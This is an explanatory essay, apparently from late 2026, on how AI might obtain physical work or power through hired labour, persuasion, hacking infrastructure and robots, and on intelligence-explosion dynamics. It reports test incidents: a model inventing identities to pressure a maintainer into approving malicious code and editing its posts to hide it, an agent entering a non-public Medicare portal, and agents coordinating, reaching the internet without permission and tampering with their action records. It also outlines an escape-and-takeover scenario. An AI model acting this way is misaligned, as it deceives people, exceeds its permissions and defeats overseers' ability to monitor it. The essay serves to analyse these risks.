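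The advertisement does not show that David ever got the drink. Krook describes the site's users as coders, people hoping to profit from a trend and people looking for something funny to post. Some users call the site a scam because the company relies on cryptocurrency and reveals little about how it works or who funds it. A count of listings would therefore be a poor measure of how much physical work AI has obtained. A useful count would include only jobs with evidence of both the work and the payment, and would separate jobs that an AI chose from those where it relayed its user's request.

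Krook seems right to treat RentAHuman as a prototype. Ordinary labour platforms matter more because they already have many workers and a payment system those workers trust. An AI with a user's account could hire someone through them without the worker knowing the customer was a machine.

Krook worries most about jobs whose purpose is hidden. An AI could hire several people to do tasks that each seem harmless, without telling any of them the whole plan. The workers would not have intended a crime, the AI cannot legally form criminal intent, and the user may have asked for something legal. Krook calls this a responsibility gap and proposes holding users and workers liable for well-known risks even when nobody can prove intent.

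The shop trials suggest one reason such a plan would be difficult today. Mona's staff could explain the problem with the eggs because they knew they were running a café. A worker who doesn't know what a job is for can't notice that the instructions make no sense or suggest a better way of doing it. An AI that hides its purpose therefore loses much of the human help that has made up for its mistakes. With better planning and memory, it would need less of that help, so secrecy should become easier as AI improves.

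### How far can AI change people's minds?

Persuading people to help would be cheaper than paying them and would not require a bank. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on persuasion by conversational AI. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom took part. The researchers used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues, and compared the people who talked to the models with a control group that no AI had tried to persuade.

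A conversation with an AI moved people's opinions by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The researchers estimated that an AI made as persuasive as possible would move them by about 16 points, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. If the average shift faded at the same rate, fewer than four points would be left.

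Training a model to persuade and telling it how to argue increased its persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual did. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested AI persuasion on something closer to a real decision, the choice between candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. Before the election, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,300 people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two main candidates. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland,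 opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

These effects are large enough to matter in a close election, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI could get someone to damage a power station. Changing a survey answer is easy and carries no risk of arrest. A harmful act requires someone to overcome their conscience and their fear of being caught, usually for days, while friends or relatives have a chance to object. An average shift of 9 points could also come entirely from people moving from mild disagreement to mild agreement, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people would now do whatever the AI asked. The effects are more relevant to small favours such as signing a petition, since someone who already half agrees may need only a little encouragement.

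But an AI looking for helpers does not need to persuade the average person. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man who told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied that this was "very wise" and assured him he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. Chail already intended to kill her before this conversation, but the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted.

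An AI could search for such people by talking to a huge number of others. Suppose it approached a million people, and one in 100,000 agreed to do something seriously harmful while one in 1,000 reported the conversation. It would gain ten helpers and cause a thousand reports. Approaching only people who seemed likely to agree would improve that ratio. A companion chatbot that millions of people already confide in would not need to approach anyone, but the company that runs it can read the conversations, so someone looking for the pattern might notice it.

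### The July 2026 test

The clearest recent case of an AI putting pressure on a real person happened by accident, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the task 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do.

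In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to other people to get them to run harmful code. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says several cases came close and that harm was avoided because people were careful.

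The model had no instructions to deceive anyone, but also none against deceiving people or using the open internet. In some runs, a mistake made the task appear impossible to solve within the model's limits, but AISI found that the model sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed. AISI tested the models in a configuration that is not available to the public, and says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

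Anthropic first responded in August with a statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), that called for a broader conversation about how to test increasingly capable agents safely. Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a detailed analysis of this incident and of three others in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. In October, the company published its findings on Mythos 5 in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

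Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test to find out whether the model thought the people were part of the simulation, which might excuse its behaviour. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons did not support that conclusion. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was worse.

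Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they are more likely to recognise tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If it is because they recognise tests, the improvement might not last outside a laboratory.

The incident involved no physical work, and approving code takes only a few clicks. But it weakens the idea that an AI would try to manipulate strangers only if a human criminal were behind it, because Mythos 5 started doing so in pursuit of an ordinary test score. It failed because its target had a reason to be suspicious and a habit of checking. Software maintainers expect bad code from strangers, while a delivery driver has less reason to check what is inside a package.

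### Could an AI direct people who lack the skill?

Willing workers who cannot do the job are of limited use unless an AI can talk them through it, as in Cotra's example of unskilled people with earpieces.

The best test so far offers only partial support for the idea that an AI could get physical work done through people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little experience attempt the same biology tasks in a real laboratory over several weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned about half to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone.

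About 5% of the AI group (four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet group (five people), so the trial found no significant gain from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though that could also be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest drop to more than double.

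The trial therefore rules out a large benefit from the models of the time, but not a smaller, useful one. Someone can know every step of a laboratory procedure and still spoil the sample by holding an instrument at the wrong angle, and a written answer won't reveal that mistake to them.

The people in this trial had to know what to ask, whereas an AI with a camera could watch the worker's hands and correct mistakes as they happened. The trial also used old models, and their successors are much better at computer work. But Luna's trouble with the electrical cover suggests that AI still has difficulty following a worker's actions from pictures. Repeating the trial with late-2026 models, live video and a worker who just follows the AI's instructions would give a much better idea of how well AI can direct human labour, and how much that might add to the economy.

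In the meantime, an AI is better off hiring people who already know the work. The Stockholm baristas did not need Mona to teach them to make coffee, and an AI that wants a wall painted can look for a painter. This works for common trades but much less well for the people who run chip factories, because they are few, already employed and likely to ask why a stranger wants their help.

### What could an AI get done today, and who would notice?

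An AI can probably already pay people to do a single errand. An agent with a funded account can order goods, book a courier or hire a cleaner, and most of the people involved would have no reason to wonder who the customer was. The user might notice an unfamiliar charge. Banks and platforms have the records that would link several errands, but they look mainly for fraud and stolen cards, so a series of small, honest payments could easily go unnoticed.

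An AI could also run a small business if a human owner provides the legal identity and tolerates the losses. Such a business is very visible, since it has a landlord, employees and tax returns, but people could see all of these without noticing anything wrong. The number of such businesses may soon grow. Slashdot reports that in September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent that people can put in charge of a company, with access to email, phone and banking. It began as a research preview with a waiting list.

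None of these trials came close to employing the thousands of workers, let alone tens of millions, that an AI might need to keep itself running. Luna spent $40,000 in about five months to keep one shop open with a handful of employees. At that rate, a thousand such shops would cost $96 million a year, and each would need someone to sign the lease. Recruiting people through secret persuasion looks even less practical at that scale, because many people would report it long before the work was finished.

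Ordinary trade is a more plausible route to large amounts of physical work. When a company buys steel, it pays an invoice and thousands of people do their usual jobs. It does not have to persuade the miners, hire the furnace workers or explain what the steel is for. An AI could get physical work done in the same way if it ran a profitable company whose human directors accepted its decisions. Workers would have little reason to refuse, since each order would look like normal business. The few people in a position to stop the AI would be the directors, who would be making money from it.

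## Can an AI gain physical power by breaking into infrastructure and machines?

Hiring a painter or buying steel takes money and may raise questions, but an AI that broke into a pump's controller could affect the physical world without paying or persuading anyone. The pump runs whenever its controller receives the right command, whoever sent it. Human hackers have already cut off electricity, heating and water in this way. But they have been much better at stopping machines than at using them, and an AI would have to use machines to build or repair anything.

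### How do hackers get from an office to a pump?

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment in power grids, water plants and factories. Engineers often describe an industrial site as a stack of levels, called the Purdue model. Pumps, valves and sensors are at level 0. Small computers at level 1 control them, operators watch them on screens at level 2, and the systems at level 3 coordinate the whole plant. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's office network and its connection to the internet. A well-designed site has a buffer zone, level 3.5, between the office network and the plant.

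Many industrial plants once had no link to outside networks. Companies added links so that managers could follow production and suppliers could maintain equipment without a visit, but hackers can use them too. Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026), a briefing for industrial security staff, explains that such attacks typically begin in office systems and can reach the remote-access routes into the plant. It recommends separating the office and plant networks, requiring more than a password for every remote login, and accepting logins to plant computers only from a few known machines.

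Hackers can't reach some safeguards, such as a spring-loaded valve that releases a boiler's pressure at a set point regardless of what the computers do. Other safeguards are computers, which can be hacked. In 2017, hackers broke into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, but they made a mistake that shut the plant down and led to their discovery.

An attack on a company's office computers can also stop its plant without reaching the plant's controls. In 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company closed the pipeline for about five days as a precaution and paid a ransom of roughly $4.4 million.

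### Why is stopping a machine easier than using it?

A hacker can cut off a town's water by stopping the pumps. Running the waterworks for some other purpose is harder, because the hacker would have to keep the water clean enough to avoid complaints, respond when a filter clogged, and hide all this from staff who can walk over and read the gauges. The staff can also disconnect the network and run the plant by hand.

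The difference grows with time. Suppose staff have a 2% chance of noticing an intruder on each day that the intruder operates the equipment. An intruder who needs one day to cause a blackout has a 98% chance of going unnoticed for that long. The chance falls to 55% over a month and to about one in 1,600 over a year.

Hijacking a machine also doesn't give it new abilities. A hacker who controls a power station can make it generate electricity, but someone still has to replace its worn bearings.

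The most famous case of lasting control is Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010. It altered their speed over months while the operators' screens showed normal readings. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses Stuxnet as an example of an attack that only states or highly skilled specialists could carry out, and warns that AI could give many more people the same ability. But Stuxnet took years to prepare, worked against one particular set of equipment and used its control only to break things.

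Disruption could still bring an AI power indirectly, through threats. An AI that could black out a city might demand money or labour not to do it. Colonial Pipeline paid its ransom within about a day. But a threat reveals that there is an attacker and gives everyone else a reason to disconnect their equipment. An AI that ran on the same grid would also be threatening its own electricity supply.

### What have attacks on power and water done?

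The best-documented cyberattacks on a power grid took place in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and governments have blamed Russian military hackers for them. The table compares them with three later attacks in Europe.

| Attack | Effect on the public | Duration | How people dealt with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost electricity | Up to six hours | Staff drove to substations and restored power by hand |
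| Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's supply failed | About an hour | Staff restored power by hand |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | More than 600 blocks of flats lost heating in freezing weather | Nearly two days | Engineers repaired the heating controls |
| Bremanger, Norway, April 2025 | A dam released extra water, but nobody was hurt | About four hours | Staff noticed and closed the valve |
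| Poland, December 2025 | Nobody lost power or heating | No outage | Wind and solar farms kept generating while staff dealt with damaged controllers |

The Norwegian dam released about 500 litres of water a second and about 7 million litres in all, or roughly three Olympic swimming pools. The Polish attack was far more ambitious. According to CERT Polska, the country's cyber response team, it hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator, but the attackers failed to interrupt the heating.

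Attacks on water systems have been smaller. In late 2023 hackers left fewer than 200 Irish households without water for two days. At about the same time, others disabled a controller at a waterworks in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff there switched to manual operation, and nobody lost water.

Most of these attacks ended within hours because people could reach the equipment and knew how to work it without the computers. In a larger attack, there might be too few of these people to restore everything that quickly. If a company has 50 repair crews and each can restore one substation an hour, it would need one hour to recover from an attack on 50 substations and 60 hours to recover from an attack on 3,000. Physical damage would take much longer to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a cyberattack could burn out large transformers, which can take years to replace.

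An AI might therefore cause more harm than past hackers just by attacking many places at once. It would still be a long way from causing human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a claim of severe disruption is much weaker than a claim of extinction, and that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not establish the steps after it.

### What has AI added so far?

The strongest evidence comes from simulated networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI test in which a model attacks a small, weakly defended company network. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI called the model a step up from earlier ones. But the reporter Quinn noted that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

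By December, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a much harder simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the public versions might refuse the same task. Despite its name, Zero Energy is an enterprise network, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so the result is stronger evidence about breaking into a company than about operating its machinery.

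The closest test to an attack on infrastructure is Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it before. In October, Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported on new research also suggesting that AI is improving at such attacks. But a simulated plant has no workers who might hear a pump start at the wrong time, and completing an attack does not show that a model could control the plant afterwards.

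Epoch AI also distinguishes finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI thought it much less clear that the model was better at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that.

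AI agents have also broken into real systems without being told to attack. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to study public spending on medicines. The agent tried several ways to get the information and eventually opened files that were not public. The Australian government found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

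The delay in discovering and reporting the breach was more worrying than the damage. OpenAI told Coker's sources that it discovered the breach only in August, while reviewing records of model misbehaviour. It then waited until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, to email a general government mailbox. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised, and that Australia now plans a regulator that would require companies to report such incidents quickly. If the agent had stopped a pump, somebody would probably have noticed the same day, but an intruder that only looked around a plant's network and came back later might stay hidden for as long as this one did.

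This agent and Mythos 5, which attacked a real software project during AISI's July test, were both pursuing ordinary tasks. Most attackers who use AI are still people with their own aims. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and November. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC added that a typical attacker could already have had every ability the tools gave them.

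One of those tools, ARTEX, began as a free program for testing an organisation's own defences. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers were misusing it within weeks of its release in July. The website that hosted ARTEX removed it on 8 October, but a search of internet records up to late November found 8,427 installations, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of these belong to researchers and defenders rather than attackers, but the increase shows that removing a tool does little to stop its spread once people have copies.

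On 5 December the FBI warned that people had been using AI in attacks on critical infrastructure organisations around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to numerous attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure organisations. The warning is less alarming for power and water than it sounds, because the FBI named no victims and described attacks that ranged from scouting a network to stealing data, without mentioning any that disrupted physical equipment. ThreatRoundup explains that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

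The need for supervision may not last. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that even the strongest models needed people to direct them and check their results. Seven months later, the two OpenAI models needed no help with Zero Energy. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

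### Can defenders use AI just as well?

Defenders can use the same skill as attackers to find flaws, and then repair them. For this reason, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview before attackers could get anything similar, along with up to $100 million in computing credits. In April 2026, 21 major organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more, according to Epoch AI. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the latest models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

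Some of this increase must come from the extra money and attention. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. This is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that repeated checking can leave very few flaws to find.

Software makers have responded quickly. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). When that article appeared on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC published its warning about a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

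Power and water companies have a harder time fixing software flaws than software makers do. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "patch lag", the delay between the release of a repair and its installation. A web browser updates itself within days, but a power station may run the same program for decades because it cannot stop to install a new one, or because the company that wrote the program no longer exists. According to POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article from the equipment maker Siemens Energy, an AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes, while a utility takes months to recover. Patch lag is a real problem, though Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in utilities' worries about it.

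In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), David Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders for now. An attacker whose AI crashes a computer can try another one, but a defender who lets an AI change settings at a waterworks could cut off the water by mistake, so somebody has to approve each change. AI can still help defenders without touching live equipment. *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes how US officials use it to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another.

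A more lasting defence is to prove that a program cannot fail in certain ways. In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made components that other programs use. A separate program can check each step of such a proof. This work was very slow before AI. The proofs for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

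A proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. Some of the new proofs show that a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, but they don't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistakes. A proof also can't stop an employee from reusing a password. In the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems during security tests. According to Martin's article on attackers and defenders, most of them got in by basic means such as exposed login details. Better software would therefore prevent many of the clever attacks, but many simple ones would still work.

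### Which order gives hackers more to seize?

If AI masters software first, it becomes highly skilled at hacking while there are still few capable robots to take over. The few humanoid robots now in use could not run even one large industry. A hacker could use factory robot arms to stop an assembly line or injure a worker, but could not send them to repair a power line, because most are bolted to the floor.

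Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI that has escaped human control gains a "physical foothold" by hacking humanoid robots. It uses the robots to spread biological weapons, then slowly rebuilds infrastructure under its own control once people can no longer resist. They add that other plans could be faster and depend less on robots.

The first half of this plan needs only a few robots for a short time, and an AI that could pay or deceive a few people might not need any. The second half needs enough robots to do mining, manufacturing and robot repair for years, so several thousand stolen machines would not be enough. They would soon need spare parts, and many of today's humanoids run for only a few hours between charges. Hacked robots therefore add little to what a software-first AI could already do until there are enough of them to replace a large workforce.

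A robot's skill depends on who or what controls it, as the difference between human operators and AI models in *RoboDojo* showed. A hijacker with better AI than the owner's could therefore quickly make a clumsy robot much more capable. This makes robots worth counting even while their software is poor, and what they can do today may understate what a future attacker could do with them.

Robots on sale already have serious security flaws. In 2024 hackers took over household vacuum cleaners in several US cities and shouted insults at the owners through the speakers. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids, had a flaw that could let one hijacked robot infect others nearby. Such flaws would be far more dangerous in a machine that can lift a patient out of bed than in a vacuum cleaner,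 which can frighten its owner but do little else.

In the robotics-first order, the world would fill with such machines before AI could attack or defend them well. Human hackers would be the main threat at first, and they would be slower and fewer than AI attackers. Manufacturers could learn from their attacks, as carmakers did in 2015, when two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. But many robots would be old by the time AI learned to hack. Some of their manufacturers would have gone out of business, and the robots' owners would be reluctant to stop a harvest or close a hospital ward to install fixes.

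People would also be less able to recover from an attack by hand. Ukraine's electricity returned within hours because workers could drive to the substations. If robots had done that work for ten years, few people might remember how to do it, and the robots that could restore the power might themselves be under attack. An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could then do far more damage by making the robots stop.

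### Which world is worse once AI has both skills?

Whichever skill AI masters first, the world will eventually have capable robots and AI that can hack them. The order affects how many robots people build before they have good defences. Suppose that, when AI first has both skills, a software-first world has a million robots, 10% of them with flaws an AI can exploit, while a robotics-first world has 100 million, half of them with such flaws. An AI could seize 100,000 robots in the software-first world and 50 million in the robotics-first one. These figures are invented, but a robotics-first world would have more robots, and a larger share of them would be vulnerable because more of their software would date from before AI could check it.

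On this point software-first looks safer, provided that manufacturers use the time before AI masters physical manipulation. They could have AI search a robot's software for flaws and prove its most important parts correct before the robot leaves the factory, and they could plan how to halt or recall it. But a company six months behind its rivals may decide to sell its robots first and fix the flaws later, and then the software-first world would also end up with a large, insecure fleet.

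The advantage also depends on the attacker coming from outside. In a software-first world, AI will probably write most of the robots' code, and general models like the ones that did well in the autumn robot tests may control the robots directly. An AI that already controls a robot does not need to hack it. If the same untrustworthy model ran ten million robots, it could have more physical power than any hacker, and the owners' passwords and separate networks would not stop it.

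Mastering robotics first would avoid this danger as long as people wrote the robots' software. Mastering software first offers a partial remedy, because people can check a security proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. They would still have to decide what to prove. They can fairly easily state that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, but nobody knows how to state mathematically that a robot will never act against its owner.

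## Could mastering software first speed up AI research too much to manage?

The strongest argument against mastering software first is that AI research is mostly computer work. Researchers write code, run experiments on large numbers of chips and study the results on a screen. An AI that had mastered computer work could do all of this, so AI research might be the first field it transformed. Much more capable systems could then arrive within months, before people had any practice with machines that can do most jobs.

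In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work, because the companies can measure the results easily, have more data on their own methods than anyone else, and would gain a large lead by automating research first. The group, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, thinks AI will probably do most of this research within a few years and may do all of it.

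Fast progress would be hardest to manage where AI can design a threat on a computer but the defence requires physical work by people. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses copy themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines, transport them and inject them into one patient at a time. Mastering software first makes this mismatch worse, because AI would speed up design while factories and clinics still worked at human speed.

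People could also lose track of the research itself. If they no longer do the work, they have fewer chances to notice problems and eventually lose the skill to recognise them. A misaligned AI could then pass its aims on to the systems it helps to build. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about 1,200 of its internal agents had coordinated through a makeshift message board when they were supposed to complete hacking tests separately. The agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

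### How could AI speed up its own development?

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and tools, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML do today, and the better chips it designs run better AI. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories that make more chips for AI.

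| Loop | Whose work AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI researchers | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Researchers at chip firms | Many months to change factories and make new chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Everyone who builds and runs chip factories | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

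The last column refers to effective compute, which combines the number and quality of chips with software efficiency. If a new training method gets the same result from half the chips, effective compute doubles. A trillionfold increase would produce about four jumps in ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if the recent relationship between effective compute and ability continued. The trillionfold figure is a guess based on other guesses. It assumes that training an AI to the level of a top human would at first take 100,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses to learn, and that software could eventually become ten million times more efficient than the brain.

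The loops can also run at the same time. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% for all three. These estimates exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

An AI that had mastered computer work could run the software loop and do much of the research for the chip technology loop, but the production loop would need robots. The AI would probably take on chip research later than AI research, because much of the knowledge passes between specialists inside chip firms and researchers have to test new designs physically. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace on a fixed stock of chips, is therefore the most sudden possibility and the one that mastering software first makes most likely.

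### When would progress keep accelerating?

Automating research would speed it up at first, but progress could then slow as good ideas became harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But doubling efficiency again requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. With twice as many researchers to do that work, the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of

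2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Each doubling of software efficiency is faster than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. Forethought cites Davidson and Houlden's estimate that r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what these values would mean if the first doubling took four months, a figure chosen for illustration. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

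| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 6,000 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | About 2 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | About 10 months |

The range therefore includes values of r at which progress would slow down and values at which it would speed up. But r = 1 is a less abrupt threshold than it sounds. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take just under five years at r = 0.9 and about two and a half years at r = 1.1. Governments would find even the slower of these difficult to manage, though progress would be slowing slightly.

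The formula assumes that r stays constant as discoveries accumulate, that doubling the number of AI researchers exactly doubles their output, and that they never run short of chips for experiments. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to train a new model. At r = 1.2, the fourth doubling would already take less than three months, and training a leading model today takes about three months. Companies can improve an existing model faster than that, but probably not indefinitely. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the time for each trip around the loop rapidly shrinks towards zero. Even if it doesn't, progress could still be faster than exponential.

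### What do newer estimates of r show?

Newer estimates are also close to 1. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they found a good chance that r is above 1, but their range also includes values below 1. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9.

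The data behind these estimates are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which could miss useful work elsewhere. The estimates also come from years when companies were buying many more chips, so some of the progress that looks like better software may have depended on those purchases. If so, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

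Chan and colleagues use the average of the three fields to estimate how fast an explosion would be. Each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, and after 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today. But this assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which seems optimistic, since large groups often duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace, the same r would give a tenfold speed-up in about two years.

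Tadepalli (2026), who gives the newest estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single r hides the difference between efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per chip on the tasks it has already mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and do less of each. In a model with just one r, enough first-year computer science students could replace a brilliant researcher such as Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible.

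An explosion in this model requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency progress. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In repeated simulations using values drawn from these ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. It happened in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore be more informative than another capability benchmark. The 49% figure doesn't account for a shortage of chips for training or experiments, so the true chance could be lower.

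### How much AI research does AI already do?

AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies, but code is only part of the work. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research. If coding took half of a researcher's time, an AI that wrote all the code instantly would only double their output.

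A more useful figure is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI still fails at some of the harder parts of research. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 could not solve some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

METR, the organisation where Cotra works, has produced the best evidence on how much faster AI is improving as a result. It spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on a combined index of benchmarks as they did over the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

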